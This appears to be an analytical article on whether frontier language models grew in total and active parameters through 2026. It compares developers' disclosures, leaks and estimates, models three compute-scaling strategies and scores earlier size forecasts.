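Developers' statements can replace some of these estimates with known sizes. The best evidence is a technical report or a model card, the summary that a developer publishes alongside a model. If the weights are also public, anyone can count the parameters. An executive who names a size should know the figure, but may be describing a model that the company has not finished. News outlets with good sources sometimes report sizes that the company never confirms. An anonymous leak is weak evidence, even if many websites repeat it.

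### Open-weight flagships

The table compares the leading general-purpose open-weight models of five developers from one generation to the next. A growth factor below 1 means the count fell.

| Models compared | Total parameters | Growth | Active parameters | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) → V4-Pro (April 2026) | 671 billion → 1.6 trillion | 2.4 | 37 → 49 billion | 1.3 |
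| Kimi K2 (July 2025) → K3 (July 2026) | 1.04 → 2.8 trillion | 2.7 | 32.6 → 104 billion | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) → Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | 235 → 397 billion | 1.7 | 22 → 17 billion | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 → Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 397 billion → 2.4 trillion | 6.0 | 17 → 95 billion | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.5 (July 2025) → GLM-5 (February 2026) | 355 → 744 billion | 2.1 | 32 → 40 billion | 1.3 |
| GLM-5 → GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 744 → 753 billion | 1.0 | 40 → 40 billion | 1.0 |
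| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) → Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 405 → 400 billion | 1.0 | 405 → 17 billion | 0.04 |

Nearly all these counts originally came from the developers. The model card for *GLM-5*, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives the figures for GLM-5 and GLM-4.5. Alibaba puts the total and per-token parameter counts in its models' names, so Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token. The Qwen3.5 figures come from AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.5 with open-weight 397B model and broader language support*, and the GLM-5.2 figures come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

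Total and active parameter counts both rose from DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, from Kimi K2 to K3, from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 and from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5. With Qwen3.5, Alibaba increased the total and reduced the active count. Z.ai hardly changed either count after GLM-5, and the extra 9 billion parameters in GLM-5.2 may only reflect a different way of counting. Meta kept its total at about 400 billion but switched from a dense to an MoE design, which cut the active count by a factor of 24.

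When Meta released Maverick, it was still training a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. It used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick. The row for Meta therefore describes the model it released, not the largest one it was building.

Growth in total parameters is a poor guide to growth in training compute. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, 2.2 times as many as V3. By the usual formula, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3, and more of that increase came from data than from active parameters. Z.ai more than doubled total parameters with GLM-5, but it raised the training data only from 23 to 28.5 trillion tokens, and compute rose about 1.5-fold.

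Even the active parameter count can be a poor guide to computation per token when the text is very long. *DeepSeek-V4* introduces two forms of attention that compress the stored record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache. One reads only selected parts of the compressed record, while the other compresses the record much more and reads all of it. With a context of 1 million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and a tenth of the KV cache, although it has more active parameters.

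DeepSeek's release also included a smaller model, V4-Flash. It has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about three quarters of V3's compute. In the company's own tests, its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. With a larger reasoning budget, the finished V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, but it did worse on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. One would expect this pattern if extra parameters mainly store facts.

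### Checking a published count

Readers can check an open model's stated size against its published design. According to Qwen, Alibaba's model team, Qwen3.8 has 92 layers with 512 routed experts each. The model's width is 8,192 and each expert's is 2,048, so an expert with the usual three matrices has about 50.3 million parameters. The routed experts therefore have 512 × 92 × 50.3 million, or 2.37 trillion, parameters in total, which is nearly all of the stated 2.4 trillion.

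Qwen's listed count of 95 billion active parameters also matches the sum of its components. Each token uses ten routed experts and one shared expert per layer, which total about 51 billion parameters across all layers. Attention, the embedding tables and the routers add roughly another 44 billion.

Outsiders can easily misjudge how many parameters a model uses per token if they know only its number of experts. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model used 50 billion parameters per token. The estimate presumably came from scaling down K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters by the fraction of experts it uses, since K3 picks 16 of 896 experts and that fraction of the total is exactly 50 billion. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* gives 104 billion.

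The difference comes from the parts that every token uses. K3's routed experts have about 33 million parameters each and work on a compressed version of the token with 3,584 numbers, half the model's full width. Sixteen of these experts in each of 92 layers total about 49 billion parameters. Attention, two shared experts per layer and the remaining components account for the other 55 billion.

### Alibaba's Max models

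Qwen3.8 is hard to reconcile with the claim that Alibaba keeps the size of its models fixed. Alibaba's paid flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, is based on Qwen3.8's open weights and adds image input, built-in tools and the ability to answer without reasoning.

The table overstates how fast that flagship grew. Alibaba kept its earlier Max models closed, and Qwen describes 3.8 as the first Max-class model in an open release. The proper predecessor of Qwen3.8 is therefore Qwen3-Max, a closed model from September 2025, rather than the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* reports that Qwen3-Max has 1 trillion parameters and that Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. From Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.8, the flagship grew by a factor of 2.4 in about eleven months. Qwen3-Max's active parameter count isn't public, so it is unclear whether computation per token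 rose as much.

Nikolić's May 2026 study included Qwen models only up to Qwen3.6. Alibaba may have kept its Max models near 1 trillion parameters until then and enlarged them only with 3.8, in which case the study was right about the period it covered. But a pause that ended within three months of the study is weak evidence of a strategy. Growth in the Max line would also have been hard to detect from the study's estimates, since its lower bound for Qwen3.6 Max was 104 billion parameters, about a tenth of Qwen3-Max's actual size.

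In Qwen's own tests, Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, up from 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max. On GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3.7-Max had left little room for improvement, the score rose from 92.4 to 92.6. Alibaba has not disclosed the size of Qwen3.7-Max, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the coding gain came from added parameters.

In August 2026, *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), put Qwen3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters. That is nearly 50% higher than Alibaba's own figure, and the published design rules it out for the open model. Image input is unlikely to explain the gap, because Kimi K3's image component has only 0.4 billion parameters. The same article calls parameter count the hardest measure to fake. That may be true of open models, but outsiders can still get the count badly wrong.

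### Growth in steps

Developers rarely enlarge their models with every release. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, every DeepSeek model between V3 and V4, including the reasoning model R1, kept V3's design and size. DeepSeek stayed at that size for 16 months, until the V4-Pro preview, which SemiAnalysis dates to April 24, 2026. Moonshot's K2.6 still had 1.1 trillion parameters that month, about the same as the original K2. K3 followed three months later with 2.8 trillion.

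A tester who compared DeepSeek-V3 with V3.2 would have found no growth and might have concluded that DeepSeek had stopped enlarging its models. Such plateaus occur because pretraining a new base model is expensive, and a developer can release several improved models from one base through post-training before pretraining another. A few releases over a year or so aren't enough to distinguish a plateau from a permanent limit. This is true of both OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's.

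Moonshot is the most explicit about wanting larger models. Its announcement of *Kimi K3* calls the model part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and says that Moonshot's models were the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. This matches the dates, since V4-Pro was the largest open model for the other three. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 linked chips, which supports the idea that rack-scale hardware made such models practical.

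### Z.ai: from a larger model to a looped one

Z.ai has both grown its models and improved them at a fixed size within a year. When it released GLM-5, it wrote that scaling "is still one of the most important ways" to make AI more efficient at producing intelligence. In November 2026 it announced GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, similar to GLM-5, and gets its extra computation from looping.

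In *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, Maier (2026) reports that a token passes once through the model's first 26 layers, twice through the next 28 and once through the last 24. Each token therefore makes 106 layer passes in a 78-layer model. If each layer requires about the same computation, this raises computation per token by roughly a third without changing either parameter count.

Looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary models with the same training budget. Z.ai therefore started from the trained GLM-5 base model and converted it into a looped model through further training. At first, the numbers inside the model grew from one pass to the next until the later layers received inputs unlike anything in their training. Z.ai added a gate that decides, for each token and each pass, how much of the new result to keep. To save memory, the second pass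 mostly reuses the cache from the first.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it has published little evidence for this. Its only controlled comparison tested a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the loop, and the looped version used about 10% more training compute.

| Test | Without the loop | With the loop | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
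| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 | 11.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 | 8.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.3 | 47.7 | 7.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions that need broad knowledge) | 71.7 | 75.1 | 3.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 | 3.3 |

The gains were largest in mathematics and science and much smaller on MMLU-Pro. This fits the earlier results for Ouro, where looping improved how well a model used facts but not how many it could store. A looped GLM-5.4 might therefore match a model three times its size on some reasoning tasks, but it is unlikely to remember as many obscure facts.

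For its flagship, Z.ai has reported only that GLM-5.4 beat GLM-5.3 in 51.1% of comparisons and lost in 23.1%, without describing the tasks or the judging. Maier also cites early outside coding tests in which GLM-5.4 took about four times as long as a competitor. The idea is spreading, though. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the American developer Thinking Machines Lab as saying that its Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token.

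### OpenAI

In April 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, Altman compared the race for more parameters to the chip industry's old race for higher clock speeds. He objected to treating size as the goal, but he allowed that parameter counts might keep rising and said that OpenAI would use smaller models if they worked better. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* goes further and treats the comparison as a prediction that the race for size was ending. Less than two years later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, so the remark is a poor guide to what the company went on to do.

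OpenAI's only recent exact figures are for open-weight models. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters and sends each token to 4 of 128 experts in each layer. It also published gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion total and 3.6 billion active parameters. The larger model has about 23 times as many total parameters as active ones, compared with 18 times for DeepSeek-V3, so OpenAI was willing to build very sparse models by then. But it designed the larger model to fit on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, so the sizes of these two models don't indicate how large its flagships are.

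The history of OpenAI's larger base models is disputed. SemiAnalysis described GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first new pretraining scale-up since GPT-4.5. But the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in an August 2026 article, *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, that every OpenAI model from o1 to GPT-5.5 came from further training of a base from the GPT-4o era, and that only GPT-6 Astra introduced a new one.

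SemiAnalysis' account is more convincing, because Li's results on shared mistakes and factual recall also point to new base models before Astra. The Wallstreetcn article also mentions a new base model, code-named Spud, that came before Astra's, which doesn't fit the history the article gives.

The figure of 10 trillion parameters for Astra comes from several unnamed people who, according to the Wallstreetcn article, leaked details of OpenAI's next model in July 2026. The article treats the figure as uncertain in some places and as fact in others. TMTPost's article calls it a rumour about GPT-6, then writes as if OpenAI had announced it, and later says that Astra has not reached 10 trillion parameters. Neither article cites an OpenAI document or a named employee for the figure, and Wallstreetcn cites no such source for its report of a still larger model, code-named Doug.

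Even a correct total parameter count would not be enough to determine how many parameters are active. To estimate the cost of training a 10-trillion-parameter model, TMTPost's article assumes 1 trillion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. With Kimi K3's ratio of about 27 total parameters to each active one, the same model would have 370 billion active parameters and need about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a third as much.

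### Anthropic

The clearest statement about the size of Anthropic's newest models is in a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic left publicly accessible by mistake and Fortune reported on in March 2026. The draft introduced a new tier above Opus and described it as larger and more intelligent than the Opus models. Because Anthropic wrote the draft, it is stronger evidence than an ordinary leak, but a draft can change before publication, and "larger" could refer to total parameters, active parameters or both.

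The statement also covers Fable, because Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with stronger restrictions. It supports the view that Anthropic made its top model larger. It doesn't establish whether Opus grew, since Anthropic kept selling Opus as a separate, cheaper line. Someone who tested only successive versions of Opus could therefore miss the growth.

There is no good source for the amount. TMTPost's article puts Mythos 5 at nearly 8 trillion parameters and GPT-5.6 at 3 to 5 trillion, but it doesn't explain how anyone arrived at these estimates, and at one point it misattributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI. It also gives the wrong size for Qwen3.8, whose size is public, so its estimates for closed models deserve little trust.

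### Google

Google's technical reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 and its model card for Gemini 3 Pro describe the models as sparse mixture-of-experts Transformers. The rise that Nikolić measured in the Flash models could therefore reflect more total parameters, more active parameters, or both. The Gemini 3 Pro card also states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one, so Google was free to change the size, but the card doesn't disclose whether it did.

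The one specific number comes from Bloomberg, which reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters to run a new version of Siri. Apple's own cloud model had 150 billion parameters. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the plans, so its figure is much better supported than the one for Astra.

But Google was building this model for one customer, within that customer's limits on cost and speed, so its own flagship could be larger or smaller. The figure also can't show whether Gemini models have grown, because there is no earlier one of known size to compare it with.

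### xAI

Musk has named more model sizes than any other executive. On November 14, 2025, he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the 3-trillion-parameter base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok-1, whose weights xAI published, has 314 billion. If Musk's figures are right, xAI's flagship model grew about tenfold from Grok-1 to Grok 3.

On April 8, 2026, Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网).

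xAI seems to have been releasing much smaller models while training the largest ones it had ever attempted. BestHub, a weak source, reports that Musk posted a plan that spring for Grok 4.3 with 0.5 trillion parameters, Grok 4.4 with 1 trillion and Grok 4.5 with 1.5 trillion. If that is accurate, Grok 4.3 had a sixth as many parameters as Grok 4.

xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by early December. On November 10, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8, then in testing, was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, and he thought Grok 5 might need another two or three months. He has said that the team spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean the model was too large to train. The ifeng article notes that xAI has not published Grok 5's final parameter count, active parameter count or training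 compute. Musk's statements are good evidence of what xAI set out to build, but the model it releases could be a different size.

### Which developers' models grew

The table places each developer on the two questions. "Unknown" means that neither the company nor a reliable report has settled the matter.

| Developer | Did total parameters grow? | Did active parameters grow? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
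| DeepSeek | Yes, 2.4 times | Yes, 1.3 times | Technical reports and open weights |
| Moonshot | Yes, 2.7 times | Yes, 3.2 times | Model cards and open weights |
| Alibaba | Yes, about 2.4 times in the Max line | Unknown in the Max line | Model card for Qwen3.8, press report for Qwen3-Max |
| Z.ai | Yes, 2.1 times with GLM-5, then no | Slightly with GLM-5, then no, though GLM-5.4 computes more per token | Model card, press reports |
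| Meta | No, from Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | No, a fall of 96% | Meta's own figures |
| OpenAI | Probably, with GPT-5.5; amount unknown | Unknown | SemiAnalysis' report and outside estimates |
| Anthropic | Probably, with Mythos; amount unknown | Unknown | Leaked draft of an announcement |
| Google | Unknown; estimates suggest growth in Flash | Unknown | Statements about design, outside estimates |
| xAI | Yes up to Grok 3, by Musk's figures; Grok 5 unreleased | Unknown | Musk's public statements |

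A leaked total doesn't show how many parameters are active. The newest Chinese models in the earlier table have sparsities between 19, for GLM-5.2, and 33, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If Grok 5 has 6 trillion parameters and a sparsity within that range, it will use between 180 and 320 billion of them on each token.

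## What each strategy implies for scaling trends and forecasts

Developers enlarge their models in steps and at different rates, but the compute they use for training has grown more steadily. A forecaster can therefore start from training compute and work out what a developer could do with it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated on November 5, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. The recent trend is the least certain because there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

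### Three ways to use 25 times the compute

Suppose a developer starts with an MoE model that has 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than was used for DeepSeek-V3. If the developer's compute grew fivefold each year, it would have 25 times as much after two years.

Under balanced growth, active parameters and data each grow about 2.2-fold a year, as in the Chinchilla split, and sparsity stays the same. Under fixed size, total and active parameters both stay the same, so data has to grow fivefold a year. Under rising sparsity, total parameters grow 2.2-fold a year while active parameters stay the same.

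| | Start | Balanced growth | Fixed size | Rising sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 250 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Sparsity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Pretraining tokens | 15 trillion | 75 trillion | 375 trillion | 375 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 300 | 300 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
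| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

Raising sparsity takes as much data as keeping the model at a fixed size, because idle parameters use almost no training compute. Adding experts makes training more efficient, but it doesn't give the developer a way to use 25 times as much compute. In Moonshot's experiments, each doubling of sparsity reduced the compute needed by about 17%. If that continued up to a sparsity of 100, the extra experts would help as much as having about 1.5 times the compute.

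Developers may not have enough text for either policy. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) assumes that they have at most 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. Balanced growth would stay well below that limit for two years, but the other two would require training on all the data almost twice.

As a rough estimate, the corrected Chinchilla formula, with active parameters as N, gives a drop in predicted loss of 0.053 for balanced growth and 0.022 for fixed size. After that, no amount of further data could lower the fixed-size model's predicted loss by more than 0.010. The formula comes from much smaller dense models and overstates the value of extra tokens in very long runs, so fixed size may do even worse.

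A developer that holds size fixed could instead leave pretraining at 15 trillion tokens and use its remaining compute for reinforcement learning. Post-training would then take 96% of the total. If post-training compute started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would have to grow about 2,400-fold in two years. The developer would need an enormous supply of new tasks, and returns from reinforcement learning eventually flatten.

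Synthetic data is another way to spend the compute without enlarging the model. Suppose a model of the same size writes ten drafts of each text and the developer keeps the best one. Writing the drafts takes 20N operations per token kept, and training on that token takes 6N. The budget then covers about 87 trillion tokens instead of 375 trillion.

Nesov projects that models will grow in both active parameters and sparsity, from 1.3 trillion active and 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 7.9 trillion active and 240 trillion total in 2028. A shortage of data accounts for part of the growth. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the assumed supply, so Nesov gives it 2.1 times as many active parameters as would otherwise be best and 2.1 passes over the data.

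Nesov acknowledges that the projection depends on many assumptions. In it, the 2026 model is pretrained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, while the largest training run Epoch AI has estimated, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year either. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to training runs becoming about 1.4 times longer each year. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, after which extending them further would not be worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and balanced growth would enlarge models 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

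The supply of chips also limits scaling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They have been expanding faster than the industry, but can continue to do so only until they use most of the supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, balanced growth would make models only about 1.6 times larger each year.

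### What an observer would see

The table shows what outsiders would observe under each of the three policies after two years. The cost estimates use Epoch AI's figure that chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, or 2.2-fold in two years. The recall estimates use the slope from Li's test of obscure facts.

| | Balanced growth | Fixed size | Rising sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per input token | up 2.3-fold | down 55% | down 55% |
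| Speed on the same chips | down by about half | unchanged | slightly lower |
| Gain in factual recall from size | about 11 points | none | about 11 points |
| Memory for 8-bit weights | 5 TB | 1 TB | 5 TB |
| Lag of open models | longer if their developers lack compute | short, if methods spread | short, but few users could run them |

An observer would need both factual recall and the price of input tokens to identify the strategy. Recall would rise by about the same amount under balanced growth and rising sparsity, and the price of input tokens would fall equally under rising sparsity and fixed size. Better recall with cheaper input would suggest rising sparsity, while better recall with more expensive input would suggest balanced growth. Profit margins, refusals and changes in training text could still mislead the observer.

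These costs are for the newest model. Under all three policies, the price of a given level of performance would fall, because developers would keep finding ways to get the same result from smaller models. Epoch AI finds that this price has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. Falling prices are therefore not evidence that the largest models have stopped growing.

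How far open models lag behind the leading models depends on how easily their developers can copy the leaders. If capability depended only on training compute, and that compute grew fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind. Epoch AI found that open models were only four months behind on average between January and May 2026, or 8 points on its capability index. Under a stricter definition of catching up, the lag was six months.

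Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. That difference equals 18 months of growth in compute, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. Better methods, distillation or both must have made up for much of the difference in compute.

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

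Under fixed size, a follower could train a student as large as the leader's model. Under balanced growth, a follower without enough compute would have to train a smaller student, which would probably fall behind on factual recall first. Under rising sparsity, anyone could download the best open models, but running one would take 5 TB of fast memory for the weights alone.

### Capability gains without growth

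The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted a line to ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and it rose by 6 points a year. A separate line for 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rose by 14 points a year.

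Some of the later models, including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, were probably larger than their predecessors, so the faster trend doesn't measure progress at a fixed size. Open models allow a more direct comparison.

| Models compared | Total parameters | Index | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → V3.2 | unchanged | 133.1 → 146.5 | 11 months |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | nearly unchanged | 140.6 → 151.0 | 9 months |
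| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April → August 2026 | presumably unchanged | 149.2 → 155.2 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → V4-Pro (April) | up 2.4-fold | 146.5 → 149.2 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2.6 → K3 | up about 2.7-fold | 151.0 → 157.3 | 3 months |

From V3 to V3.2, DeepSeek improved by 14 points a year without enlarging its model. About half of the total gain came within a month, when it added reasoning training to V3 and released R1. From R1 to V3.2, the rate was about 8 points a year. DeepSeek was also behind the frontier and could learn from the leaders, so a leading developer might not have been able to do the same.

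DeepSeek's update of V4-Pro added twice as many points as the earlier step from V3.2 to the first V4-Pro, even though the earlier step was to a much larger model. Moonshot gained more from its larger K3. Both companies also changed their data and training methods, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much of either gain came from size.

Comparing two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 better isolates the effect of reasoning, because both came out on the same day in July 2025 and have 235 billion parameters. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other scored 139.0, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the frontier.

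The cause of the acceleration is harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that developers began using long reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months. The index can't separate their effects or show how far larger models without reasoning would have improved, because Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 2 points above the non-reasoning trend for its date. GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper, scored 137.5 less than two months later.

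Even the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without built-in reasoning were already on the faster trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time. If so, reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

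The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change might not show in its data.

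### Scoring two forecasts from December 2024

When Erdil argued that frontier models had shrunk, he also made two forecasts. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models (such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, probably due in the first half of 2025) would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

The 80% forecast is hard to score because most of the model sizes are secret. The table compares the main candidates from 2025 with the 1.8 trillion parameters reported for GPT-4.

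| Model | Larger than GPT-4? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Probably, since OpenAI called it its largest model |
| Grok 3 | Yes, by Musk's figure of 3 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No, at 400 billion |
| GPT-5 | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown |

The judgement on GPT-5 is uncertain. Nesov thinks OpenAI probably built GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, which Erdil had estimated at about 200 billion parameters. If GPT-5 used the same pretrained model, it would have been far smaller than GPT-4.

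Only two of the six models are likely to have been larger, so the forecast of a majority was right only if both of the unknown ones were larger too. It was more likely wrong than right. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Erdil's score would be 0.64 if the forecast was wrong and 0.04 if it was right.

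Erdil was right that models would stop shrinking. Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, both from mid-2026, have more parameters than GPT-4 reportedly has. For most developers, the change seems to have come about a year later than he predicted.

Erdil's 60% forecast cannot be scored yet because its three years run until 2028. Tenfold growth in three years is 2.15-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, balanced growth gives 2.24-fold a year, or about elevenfold in three years. The forecast is therefore a modest bet that compute will grow more slowly or that developers will put more of it into something other than size.

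Whether models grow tenfold also depends on the starting point. Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters, which would make a tenfold increase 70 trillion. Starting from Grok 3, it would be 30 trillion. As of April 2026, the largest model that any developer had publicly said it was training was xAI's, with 10 trillion. Growth of less than tenfold still looks somewhat more likely than not, though Nesov's projection for 2028 is above 70 trillion.

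### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

By contrast, Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the market research firm Omdia had found frontier models growing by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) quotes Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell, who links the slowdown to agents that get more of their performance from using tools.

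Neither article lists the models that Omdia counted, but Omdia must have started from a figure much larger than GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Growth of 5% a year comes to 28% over five years, which would bring 175 billion to only 223 billion in 2026, far below the size of several open models.

The likely starting points are two models from 2021. *Trillions of Parameters* describes Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and WuDao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with 1.75 trillion. Growth of 5% a year from these sizes would give 2.0 and 2.2 trillion in 2026, close to the reported size of GPT-4 and to that of Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth.

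In an earlier article, Harrowell wrote that no model larger than GPT-4 had appeared since its launch in 2023. This suggests that Omdia's series relied on GPT-4's reported size and left out GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Omdia is unlikely to have included GPT-4.5 at its true size, because OpenAI has never published that figure.

The measured growth rate depends largely on the starting point. From GPT-3 in 2020 to Kimi K3 in 2026, total parameters grew 16-fold, or about 59% a year, while active parameters fell from 175 billion to 104 billion. Our World in Data reports that parameter counts in AI models have roughly doubled every year since 2010, but its estimate covers a longer period and many more kinds of models.

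Omdia's figure is plausible as a description of the largest known parameter count between 2021 and early 2026, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. The series starts at an unusual peak, when researchers were building very sparse models that were not the most capable of their time, and it ends just before K3 and Qwen3.8 came out. The figure is also not evidence that developers slowed their investment, since training compute grew about fivefold a year during the same period.

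### What parameters and compute leave out

A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its capability unless you also know its active parameter count, training data and post-training. In the projection, balanced growth and rising sparsity both produce a model with 5 trillion parameters, but the balanced-growth model does five times as much computation per token. Two DeepSeek models of very different sizes scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index. The July 2026 version of V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 154.4, and the August version of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 155.2.

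Total parameters are still useful for forecasting memory demand and, to some extent, factual recall. For general capability, training compute is a better starting point because it covers both active parameters and data. But training compute has become less reliable too, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
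| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute. It also came within a point or so of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, if the speculative estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right. Compute can still matter a great deal among models that use the same methods, but a forecaster also has to estimate how fast the methods improve.

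The compute figure for a distilled model, or student, usually leaves out the compute that its developer, or another company, used to train the teacher. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 5 × 10^24, the student's figure covers less than 5% of the combined total. A forecaster who looked only at students would conclude that training had become far more efficient, and might wrongly expect the same progress to continue without new teachers.

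Training compute totals exclude the compute a model uses for each answer. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the index, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day, scored 161.7. The Pro version probably scores higher because it uses more compute per answer, in which case its training compute would be the same. A forecast of what AI can do therefore also needs an assumption about how much users will pay per task.

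Some compute estimates are also unsuitable for testing how compute relates to capability. Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly from their benchmark scores, so using those estimates to show that compute predicts scores would be circular.

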